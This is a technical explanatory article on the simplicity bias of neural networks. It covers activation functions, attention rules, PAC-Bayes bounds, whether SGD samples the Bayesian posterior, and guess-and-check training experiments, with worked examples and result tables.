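Few people would choose tanh with σ_w = 8 in practice, but anyone building a network has to choose an activation function. *Neural Redshift* (Damien Teney and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice in untrained networks using Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into slow and fast waves. A function made mostly of slow waves changes gradually with its input and counts as simple. A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), summarises the earlier finding that ReLU is critical to the simplicity bias of typical architectures.

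The follow-up looks for activation functions that suit particular tasks better. Each candidate is a chain of straight segments through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the candidate held fixed, and an outer loop then moves the points to improve the network's performance on held-out examples. Each round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, so the candidate cannot merely suit one starting point. The follow-up measures complexity by adding up all the rises and falls in the network's output along a straight line from one training example to another.

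For image classification, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When it started from zero, it found a wave-like function that did about as well, so ReLU is not the only good choice.

Learned activation functions helped more with the following tasks:

- **Regression.** The network saw the same images but had to output the class number as a single quantity. Learned activation functions gave clearly better results, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
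- **Tables of data.** On 16 data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort examples through a series of simple tests. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied, and on some data sets a low one was best.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** Networks sometimes generalise on these only long after they have fitted the training data, a delay called grokking. Learned activation functions could remove it.

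The regression task is somewhat artificial. CIFAR-10 numbers cats 3, deer 4 and dogs 5, so an output that moves smoothly from cat to dog has to pass through deer. The numbering alone means that a network needs sharp jumps to do well. The tables come from real problems, so they are better evidence that ordinary networks can be too biased towards simple functions.

None of these comparisons isolates the prior, because changing the activation function also changes how gradient descent behaves. Complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

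### Normalisation

Many modern networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard spread and then multiplies them by learned factors. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) changed the size of these factors in CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They measured a model's simplicity by dividing its sensitivity to broad, gradual changes in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail.

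In one fine-tuned model, reducing the multiplier on the factors from 1.5 to 0.9 raised this ratio from 2.64 to 3.31, so larger factors went with a weaker simplicity bias, as larger weights did in the tanh networks. In another model, replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

But the result depends on the measure. The rises-and-falls measure that Teney and colleagues used showed no consistent trend in the same models. Chang and colleagues argue that this measure does not distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. Their models had also been trained extensively, so the ratios do not directly describe a prior.

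### Transformers and attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use several "attention heads" to calculate how much weight each position in a text gives to other positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) studied how simple transformers are by measuring their sensitivity to changes in the input bits. Reviewing this work, Mingard and colleagues say the findings resemble the low sensitivity of random fully connected networks. Sensitivity also correlated well with other measures of complexity in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

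A bias towards low sensitivity should make parity difficult to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity tasks to compare transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the fully connected networks used in the 7-bit experiments. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden subset of about half the bits, which the network has to identify. Raising d makes the task harder, and flipping some labels at random adds noise.

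The transformers were less easily misled by noise than the MLPs, but they had trouble learning parities over long strings, even with a lot of data. The MLPs improved steadily on long strings as the training set grew. Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

Other differences between the two models could account for some of the transformer's resistance to noise. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It also trained with two regularisers, weight decay and dropout, while the MLP had neither. Paren left the sizes unmatched on purpose, arguing that no single way of matching the two architectures is clearly fair.

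The difficulty with long strings is partly due to training speed. With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformer more distinct examples could lower its final accuracy. Its accuracy on the training examples was also low, so it had not yet fitted the data, and the result is only weak evidence about its inductive bias. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren increased the number of steps in line with the training set size.

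The rule that sets attention weights can also vary. The usual rule, softmax, makes a head's weights across positions add up to one, so more weight on one position means less on the others. A sigmoid rule sets each weight separately. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, trained small language models of 124 million parameters with different mixtures of the two rules and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

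| Text | All softmax heads | All sigmoid heads |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text, as in training | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 47.24 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 11.67 |

The sigmoid and softmax models were almost equally good on text like the training data. On other kinds of text the gaps were often much larger, and sigmoid heads tended to do better on long technical documents while softmax heads tended to do better on short informal ones. A test on familiar text would therefore have missed most of the effect of the choice of head. Kang and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the functions their models learned, so the differences may have nothing to do with simplicity.

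## Training as conditioning the prior on the data

The Bayesian account of training makes the link between a network's prior and its generalisation exact. It treats training as if it only discarded the functions that disagree with the training data. Let P(S) be the sum of P(f) over all functions that match every example in the training set S. Then

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

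This is the posterior over functions. P(S), known as the marginal likelihood, is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. It is the same for every f, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the functions that fit, and on this account every preference among them comes from the prior. If one fitting function was a thousand times as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards.

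Suppose the two-input perceptron from earlier has one training example, with input (1,0) and output 1. Three functions fit: "x₁ and not x₂" and "copy x₁", with prior probability 1/8 each, and "x₁ or x₂", with 1/4. So P(S) is 1/2, and the posterior probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. On the unseen input (1,1), the last two functions output 1, so the posterior probability of a 1 is 3/4. On (0,1), only the last function outputs 1, so the probability is 1/2.

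One could sample from this posterior by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the data, which is half of them in this example. For a large training set, P(S) is far too small for this to work, so people use SGD instead. The account therefore also needs the claim that SGD finds each function with a probability close to P(f|S).

### From the prior to test error

If the claim holds, P(S) alone is informative about test error. The guarantee for finite classes contained ln |H| because it treated all functions in the class alike. In an appendix to their preprint on the 7-bit problem, Mingard and colleagues describe a version for unequal priors, which replaces ln |H| with ln(1/P(f)). This version gives a better guarantee for a function with high prior probability than for an improbable one that fits the same data.

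PAC-Bayes bounds go further and cover a learner that draws its function from a distribution. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Suppose the learner draws f from the posterior after seeing m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and then at least 1 − γ over the draw of f,

accuracy of f on fresh examples ≥ (δ γ P(S))^(1/m).

The proof twice uses the fact that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. A function with accuracy a fits m independent examples with probability a^m. Its score is 1/a^m if it fits and 0 if it does not, so its average score over training sets is at most 1. The prior-weighted average of all functions' scores therefore also has a mean of at most 1, and exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. When it does not, the average score under the posterior is at most 1/(δP(S)),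 because only fitting functions contribute and dividing by P(S) converts the prior average into the posterior average. By the same fact, a function drawn from the posterior then has a score above 1/(γδP(S)) with probability at most γ. Otherwise 1/a^m is at most 1/(γδP(S)), which rearranges to the bound.

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) derives a bound of this type, with extra terms that matter little when m is large.

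A tiny P(S) can still give a good guarantee. Take 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and let δ and γ both be 0.01. If P(S) is e^(−1000), or about 10^(−434), the bound guarantees an accuracy of 90%. The guarantee depends on how much of the remaining prior each new example rules out, which here is about a tenth on average. For random labels it is about half. The probabilities of the 2^10,000 possible labellings of the inputs sum to one, so a random labelling has a P(S) of 2^(−10,000) on average, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to just under 50%, which is chance. Unlike bounds based on the architecture alone, this one can differ between true and random labels, because P(S) depends on the labels.

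Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their bound in over 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound gave a reasonable guide to the size of the error and tracked how the error changed across datasets, architectures and training set sizes. It could not capture the effects of the optimiser or the network's width. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, notes that the bound does not respond to training settings because it is defined only by the prior and the data.

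*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher marginal likelihood implies a stronger guarantee in bounds of this family, but argues that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to how well those networks generalise. The bound also covers only new samples from the training distribution, whereas the posterior assigns a probability to each possible answer on any input, including inputs unlike the training data. But the posterior describes a trained network only if SGD samples from it.

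### A case where gradient descent samples exactly

In a linear model, gradient descent from a random start can produce exact posterior samples. For example, a model might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with each weight drawn from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). To fit a single training example with input (2,1) and target 1, the weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The posterior comes first. The solutions form a line in the plane of weights, running in the direction (1,−2). The data fix the component of the weights along (2,1), at right angles to this line, and leave the component along the line free. In a standard Gaussian the two components are independent, so fixing one does not affect the other. The posterior is therefore

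(w₁, w₂) = (2/5, 1/5) + z (1, −2)/√5,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The mean, (2/5, 1/5), is the point on the line nearest to the origin.

We now train the model by gradient descent on half the squared error. The current error is r = 2w₁ + w₂ − 1, and the gradient is r times (2,1), so every step moves the weights along (2,1) and leaves their component along (1,−2) unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves r. If the weights start at (1,1), r is 2. The first step moves them to (0.6, 0.8), where r is 1, and they converge to (0.2, 0.6).

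Training thus sets the constrained component to the value that fits the data and leaves the other component at its random starting value, which is a standard Gaussian variable, like z. The trained weights therefore have exactly the posterior distribution. On the unseen input (1,0), the output is w₁, which has mean 2/5 and variance 1/5 under both procedures. Before training, it had mean 0 and variance 1.

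The result holds for linear models in general. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls the method "sample-then-optimise", credits it to Matthews and colleagues (2017), and writes each posterior sample as a random start plus a correction from the data. The result also applies to a neural network if only the last layer is trained, with squared error, because the output is linear in that layer's weights. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) reviews this case, including the adjustments for noisy data.

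The match depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, though. Runs that all started at (0,0) would end at the posterior mean, with no spread. An optimiser that always changed both weights by equal amounts would go from (1,1) to (1/3, 1/3), and its average prediction on (1,0) would be 1/3 instead of 2/5.

Gradient descent also no longer matches the posterior exactly in classification. Suppose the output on (2,1) only has to be positive. Under the posterior, the output on (1,0) is then positive with probability 0.85. With gradient descent that stops as soon as the example is classified correctly, the probability is 0.68, because half of the initialisations misclassify the example and end up just across the boundary, where w₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative.

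### Why a deep network might behave similarly

No such proof covers a deep network with all its layers in training, but there are less rigorous arguments. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studied SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards a minimum of the loss and then fluctuates around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the parameters it visits approximates the posterior near that minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compared SGD with the Langevin equation, a standard way of sampling from a posterior. Langevin sampling reaches each minimum with a probability proportional to that minimum's marginal likelihood. SGD would follow the same equation if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction.

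In practice the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and the Langevin argument may need far more training steps than anyone takes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue from volumes instead. Each function has a region of parameter space that produces it and a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If the regions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, the basins should differ in roughly the same way, because training is more likely to reach a much larger region. They expect this to hold only for learners whose prior is strongly biased.

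### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea by estimating both probabilities for the same functions. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 MNIST images to classify digits as odd or even. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 further images, so 2^100 (about 10^30) functions fit the training set.

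To estimate P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD finds f, they trained the network a million times from different random initial weights. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data at which the network classified every training image correctly. They recorded the labels the network gave the 100 test images and counted how often each combination of labels occurred.

To estimate the posterior, P_B(f|S), they used the infinite-width limit, where the outputs of a random network are jointly Gaussian. They used a standard formula to condition this distribution, a Gaussian process, on the training labels. They then drew a million sets of outputs for the test images from the conditioned distribution, turned each output into a label according to its sign, and again counted how often each set of labels appeared.

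The formula is for squared error. For cross-entropy, the team needed a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities, so they rescaled the results to compensate. The correction was a factor of 3.59 on MNIST and 115,000 for one network trained on film reviews. The squared-error results are therefore better evidence.

On MNIST the two sets of counts agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two estimates typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^(−30). The team repeated the comparison with film reviews from IMDb, using an LSTM, and with a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. They also randomised a fifth of the MNIST training labels. The overlap columns show how much of each method's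 probability belongs to functions that both methods found.

| Task (squared error) | Test error, trained networks | Test error, posterior | Overlap, trained networks | Overlap, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST with 20% random labels, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

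Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight. The lower overlap for film reviews is hard to interpret because the team could do only 2,200 training runs, too few to find rarer functions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a convolutional network and its Gaussian process produced the same function over 99% of the time. Their average error was 2%, so they almost always misclassified the same two images.

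The match was much worse with random labels. SGD still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but three quarters of its runs ended at other functions, and its error was more than twice as high. Shrinking the MNIST training set to 1,000 images had a similar effect. Functions found by sampling the posterior then made up only about 40% of what Adagrad, another variant of SGD, found. The argument from volumes predicts this pattern, because noisy or scarce data leave a weaker bias among the functions that fit them, so other influences on training can matter more. But this also means that the posterior is a poorer guide on harder problems, and all the clean tasks in the study were easy.

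### Optimisers and batch sizes

The posterior doesn't depend on how anyone trains the network, but the results of training do. These are the average test errors on MNIST with cross-entropy:

| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
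| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Smaller batches did better here, and a higher learning rate made up for a larger batch. With squared error, larger batches did better. The probabilities of individual functions were more informative than the averages. For example, Adam with a batch size of 32 behaved very much like RMSprop with a batch size of 128. Training with Adam for another 64 passes after the network had fitted the data lowered its error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and brought the function probabilities closer to the posterior.

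Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects and conclude that the prior is the main reason why overparameterised networks generalise.

### Two readings of the result

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, describes the result geometrically. Functions that generalise well take up large volumes of parameter space, and SGD finds functions with a probability roughly proportional to their volume. By calling SGD "Bayesian", he means only this second claim. He accepts that SGD adds its own bias but considers it small compared with that of the parameter-to-function map.

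An overparameterised system has a surface of optimal settings. According to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, the simplest guess is that an optimiser reaches a random one, distributed like the starting point but conditioned on being optimal. He takes the experiments to show that this guess is basically accurate, and he expects it to be useful for overparameterised optimisation in general.

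Skalse's reading stays close to the data, but Wentworth's extension needs evidence from other kinds of system, because the authors expect the match to fail for learners without a strongly biased prior. Even the two-weight model departs from the guess when the optimiser or the loss changes.

### Does a correlation over many orders of magnitude settle the matter?

Two probabilities that differ by a factor of five look nearly equal on a scale that spans 30 orders of magnitude, and the study's plots contain many differences of this size. If the posterior gave the best function a probability of 50% and SGD found it only 10% of the time, the difference in test error could be large.

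Of the 2^100 labellings, over half contain between 47 and 53 mistakes, and only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer. The posterior averages fewer than two. The prior is therefore enough to reduce the number of mistakes from 50 to about two, and the choice of optimiser and batch size then moves it between about one and just under three. These remaining differences are minor when explaining why networks beat chance, but the difference between an error of 2.67% and one of 1.02% is big for someone choosing a training method, and the posterior cannot explain it.

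The comparison is also limited for low-probability functions, because a million training runs can only measure probabilities above roughly one in a million. The posterior estimates span hundreds of orders of magnitude, and for nearly all of that range there are no SGD measurements to compare them with. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same trend there.

### What 100 test images can reveal

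Two networks that agree on 100 images can disagree on many others. The team used a small test set because doubling it roughly squares the number of training runs needed to see the same functions again. They found a similar match with a second set of 100 MNIST images. They also found that mistakes on different images were close to independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a whole function's probability. They suggest using this method to extend the results to larger test sets.

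But independence makes the agreement less impressive than a plot of hundreds of functions suggests. If a function's probability is a product of error rates for single images, then SGD and the posterior will agree on the functions whenever they agree on those rates. A few hard images account for most of the mistakes, and the experiment shows that both methods misclassify the same images at about the same rates.

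A more serious gap for extrapolation is that all the test images came from the same source as the training images. SGD and the posterior could match on every such image and still differ on inputs from outside the training distribution.

### Infinite width and feature learning

The most damaging objection is that a Gaussian process cannot learn features. Real networks can change their hidden layers during training so that units come to respond to patterns useful for the task, and many researchers regard this feature learning as central to the success of deep learning. In the infinite-width limit that gives the Gaussian process, the hidden layers stop adapting to the data. The architecture fixes in advance the network's measure of how similar any two inputs are, and the training labels only determine how the network uses those similarities.

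In their defence, Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gaussian processes and trained networks reached similar accuracy on standard datasets, and point out that a network's size usually has little effect on generalisation once it is large enough to fit the data. The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis, which relies on the same limit, also tracked differences in error between modern architectures such as ResNet-50. But these results concern average error, which can be the same in two learners for different reasons. Mingard and colleagues also mention a conflicting result from Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who approximated the posterior of finite networks by a different method and found larger differences from SGD.

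The team also chose wide layers to stay close to the limit, so the close match on MNIST doesn't show what happens in networks that rely heavily on feature learning. Mingard, the first author, later narrowed the claim in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025). He concludes that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks and examines how this breaks down when networks learn features. In one section, he returns to the question in the 2020 title and answers that it "depends on the neural network".

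A mismatch between SGD and the Gaussian process is ambiguous, because SGD may be departing from the network's posterior, or the infinitely wide network may have a different posterior from the real one. Distinguishing the two requires sampling the real network's weights, which Mingard and colleagues managed only for the 7-bit problem. There, SGD with cross-entropy found the most probable functions about twice as often as sampling from the true posterior did.

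## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

If the network and the training set are both small, one can sample the posterior of a finite-width network by drawing random weights until a draw fits every training example. Researchers call this guess and check. It uses no gradients, so the result depends only on the data, the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Loss landscapes are all you need*, used guess and check to argue for the volume hypothesis, the claim that weights that generalise well make up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. Here "volume" means probability under the distribution of random weights. If the hypothesis is true, guess and check will usually generalise well, and gradient descent doesn't need a helpful bias of its own to do the same.

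### Why guessing can generalise

Suppose some target function gives the correct label for every input, and a random network computes this function with probability p. On average, it takes 1/p draws to hit the target. The target fits any training set, so the search stops there if it hasn't already stopped at another function that fits. In effect, the learner picks from a list of about 1/p functions.

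Nobody needs the data to write this list. One could make all the draws in advance, and the training examples would only determine where on the list the search stops. The guarantee for finite classes therefore applies, with 1/p in place of the number of functions |H|. Leaving out the small term for the tolerated failure probability, it gives

error ≲ ln(1/p) / m

for m independent training examples. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, except through p.

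If p = 2^(−100) and m = 1,000, then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and the error is at most about 7%. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all 1,000 examples with probability 2 × 10^(−46), so a list of 2^100 (about 10^30) such functions would almost certainly contain none that fit.

The search may take longer than 1/p draws, but this matters little. A list ten times as long misses the target with a probability of only e^(−10), and adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version that covers such details. For p below 1/2 and a failure probability δ below 1/5, the error is below ε if m exceeds

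(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

With δ = 0.05, the guarantee in the example becomes 8%.

If the target is the only function that fits, random guessing takes about 2^100 draws to find it. A computer that checked a billion networks per second would need around 40 trillion years. We can therefore use the argument to describe what a random fitting network would be like, but random guessing is not a practical way to find one.

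If other functions also fit the training set, the search ends after about 1/P(S) draws, where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits it. This can be far fewer than 1/p. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a bound that uses P(S) instead of p and needs no assumption about a target. Apart from small terms, it agrees with the PAC-Bayes bound on accuracy, P(S)^(1/m), because 1 − P(S)^(1/m) is close to ln(1/P(S))/m when that ratio is small.

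The same reasoning proves the volume hypothesis for some values of p. In the example with p = 2^(−100) and 1,000 training examples, functions with an error above 20% fill less than a billionth of the volume of weights that fit the training data. This holds for all but an equally small fraction of possible training sets. In general, bad solutions fill little of this volume once m is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The remaining question is how large p is for the tasks that people care about.

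### Narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues found a lower limit on p for targets that a narrow network, called the teacher, can compute. The student is a wider network with random weights. Both have the same number of layers, and each weight takes one of Q equally likely values, including zero. The activation function must output zero when its input is zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, and the teacher has three hidden units while the student has 1,000. Neither has bias terms, and each weight has four possible values. The student has 101,000 weights, but it computes the teacher's function if just 1,300 of them have the right values:

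- the 300 weights into three of its hidden units, which must equal the teacher's;
- the three weights from those units to the output, which must also equal the teacher's;
- the 997 weights from the remaining hidden units to the output, which must be zero.

The other 99,700 weights can take any values, because they feed units that have no effect on the output. So p is at least 4^(−1300), and ln(1/p) is at most about 1,800. Around 18,000 training examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10%. A guarantee based on the total number of settings of the student's weights would require 1.4 million.

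The bias comes from the free weights. A function that needs few units leaves most of the student's weights free, so many weight settings compute it. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of fixed length, where the computer ignores everything after "END". Anything can follow a short program, so a random string is much more likely to start with a given short program than a given long one. If the strings instead had to stop at "END", and all valid strings were equally likely, this advantage would disappear.

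In deeper networks, each extra unit requires more fixed weights. Switching one off takes a zero on its connection to every teacher unit in the next layer, so the number of fixed weights grows with the product of the teacher's and student's widths. Fewer are required if each unit also has its own adjustable multiplier, as in some common forms of normalisation, because a single zero then switches off the whole unit. The paper also has a result for continuous weights, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer and requires that no training example lies too close to a boundary of the teacher.

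The theorem's main assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. No network has zero test error even on MNIST, so nobody knows how large a perfect teacher would have to be. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the 25% error of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. For their bound to match this figure with two-bit weights, the teacher would need a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer and about 159,000 parameters, but they could not check whether such a teacher exists. The theorem therefore explains generalisation on tasks that have a narrow teacher, but it doesn't show that classifying photographs is one of them.

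Narrow networks also differ from short programs, although Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the two are closely related because small networks can encode small logical circuits. They leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs. The parity result of De Palma and colleagues suggests that it does not for very wide random ReLU networks, since parity has a very short program but an exponentially small probability.

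In *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024), Yakir Berchenko studied randomly drawn trees instead of networks and showed that they generalise when they learn Boolean functions. His "naive algorithm" is equivalent to guess and check, and the argument again treats the learner as choosing from about 1/p functions.

Berchenko later returned to the subject in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), which argues that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias and not a separate explanation. Whether a setting of the weights "generalises well" depends on the inputs used to test it, so the volume of good solutions changes with the test, whereas P(f) depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights. This objection especially matters for off-distribution inputs. Solutions that are good on familiar images could fill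 almost all of the fitting volume, while those that are also good on unfamiliar images fill very little of it.

### Experiments with a few dozen images

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. With two classes, a function picked at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 examples. Random networks can be more or less likely than this to fit, depending on the task, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Experiments that use guess and check directly have therefore used at most a few dozen training examples.

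Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and compared guess and check with SGD started from the same distribution. They needed a way to distinguish between networks that all fit the training data. The raw loss is unsuitable for ReLU networks because multiplying the weights by a large number brings it close to zero without changing any predicted label. So they divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights before computing the loss. Among networks with similar normalised loss, the two methods had similar test accuracy. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

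Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that this comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to produce 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same because rescaling a layer of this network does not change the labels it assigns.

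Large starting weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss and its gradients are close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then practically stops, with the training images still near the boundary between the two classes. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues and moves the boundary further from the images.

Peleg and Hein also criticised the normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues had found that, at a given normalised loss, guess and check became more accurate as the network got wider. But Chiang and colleagues' measure of weight size overstates how sharply the output can change with the input, and the overstatement can grow with width, so wide and narrow networks with the same normalised loss are not comparable. When Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its steepest slope at any of the training or test images, guess and check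 became less accurate as the network got wider.

They based their own conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no normalisation. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on up to 32 MNIST images, or up to 24 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships. As the networks got wider, SGD did better, while the performance of guess and check and the probability that a random network fits the data barely changed. As the networks got deeper, guess and check did worse, and SGD either did worse or stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because deeper networks often do well when there is more data.

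In another test, they used SGD to further train networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy rose in almost all cases. Solutions that generalise as well as those SGD finds must therefore fill only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training images on this task.

Guess and check reaches 82.8% accuracy, far above the 50% expected from chance, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the generalisation. But properly initialised SGD reduces the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, which is hard to call a secondary effect. The result does not contradict the theory, because the bound guarantees almost nothing for 16 examples. It could guarantee an error below 10% only if p were above about 0.2.

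The results seem to conflict with the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, in which SGD and the approximate posterior made similar numbers of errors on MNIST. But that experiment used 10,000 training images, and the match was worse with 1,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

### Measuring volumes without waiting for a lucky guess

In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Yang and colleagues also found support for the volume hypothesis with larger training sets. They used methods that physicists use to simulate molecules, rather than guessing weights, to estimate how much of parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of the models Yang's team studied, the test performance with the largest volume at low training loss was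 similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained why Yang's results differed from those of Peleg and Hein. They tested three small convolutional networks on intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, drawn from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Each weight was either −1 or 1, so each network had a finite number of possible weight settings. The smallest network, the base model, had 2^75,958.

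They estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images right and have test accuracy Q. For this they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists invented in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy. It takes a random walk through the weight settings and improves its estimates of g along the way:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here between three and nine, and work out the new A and Q.
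2. Accept the change with probability g(old A, Q)/g(new A, Q), according to the current estimates, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination of A and Q by a factor, which starts at e (about 2.718).
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is almost exactly 1.

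For example, suppose there are only two combinations, one with 999 weight settings and the other with one. An ordinary random walk would spend 99.9% of its time in the first. With this method, each visit to the first combination raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. The two combinations can get equal visits only when their estimates have the correct ratio, 999 to 1.

The method can therefore compare volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude. To save time, the team considered only networks that made at most five mistakes on the training set and whose test accuracy fell within a limited range. They also split this range between several walks that sometimes exchanged positions. Even so, some runs took over 600 hours.

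Among settings with no training mistakes, g peaks steeply at one test accuracy, so a network sampled at random from them would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value. The team compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. The table gives the results for the base model, with each step of gradient descent using the whole training set. The last column is the error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

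| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

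### Does the advantage of gradient descent shrink?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the training set grows. On MNIST, this is true of the gap in percentage points but not of the ratio of errors. Between 30 and 600 training images, the gap between gradient descent and random sampling falls from 30.2 to 13.5 points. With 30 images, random sampling makes 1.73 times as many errors as gradient descent (71.5% against 41.3%), and with 600 it makes 2.17 times as many (25.0% against 11.5%). The gap between any two learners must shrink if both approach 100% accuracy, but the ratio of their errors need not.

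On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.66 to 1.39, so the advantage shrinks by either measure. Part of the fall may be noise in the training runs, because gradient descent did no better with 600 images than with 300, and its accuracy with 600 varied by about four points between runs. The deeper and wider networks follow the same pattern, with error ratios that rise on MNIST and fall on Fashion-MNIST between 30 and 600 images.

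The result for MNIST also depends on the training method. When the networks are trained on small random batches instead of the whole training set at once, the base model's error ratio falls from 1.62 to 1.37, while the ratios for the other two networks rise. These runs varied even more, by up to ten points.

Gradient descent made better use of the data throughout the range the team could test. In all six combinations of network and dataset, it was more accurate with 300 images than random sampling was with 600.

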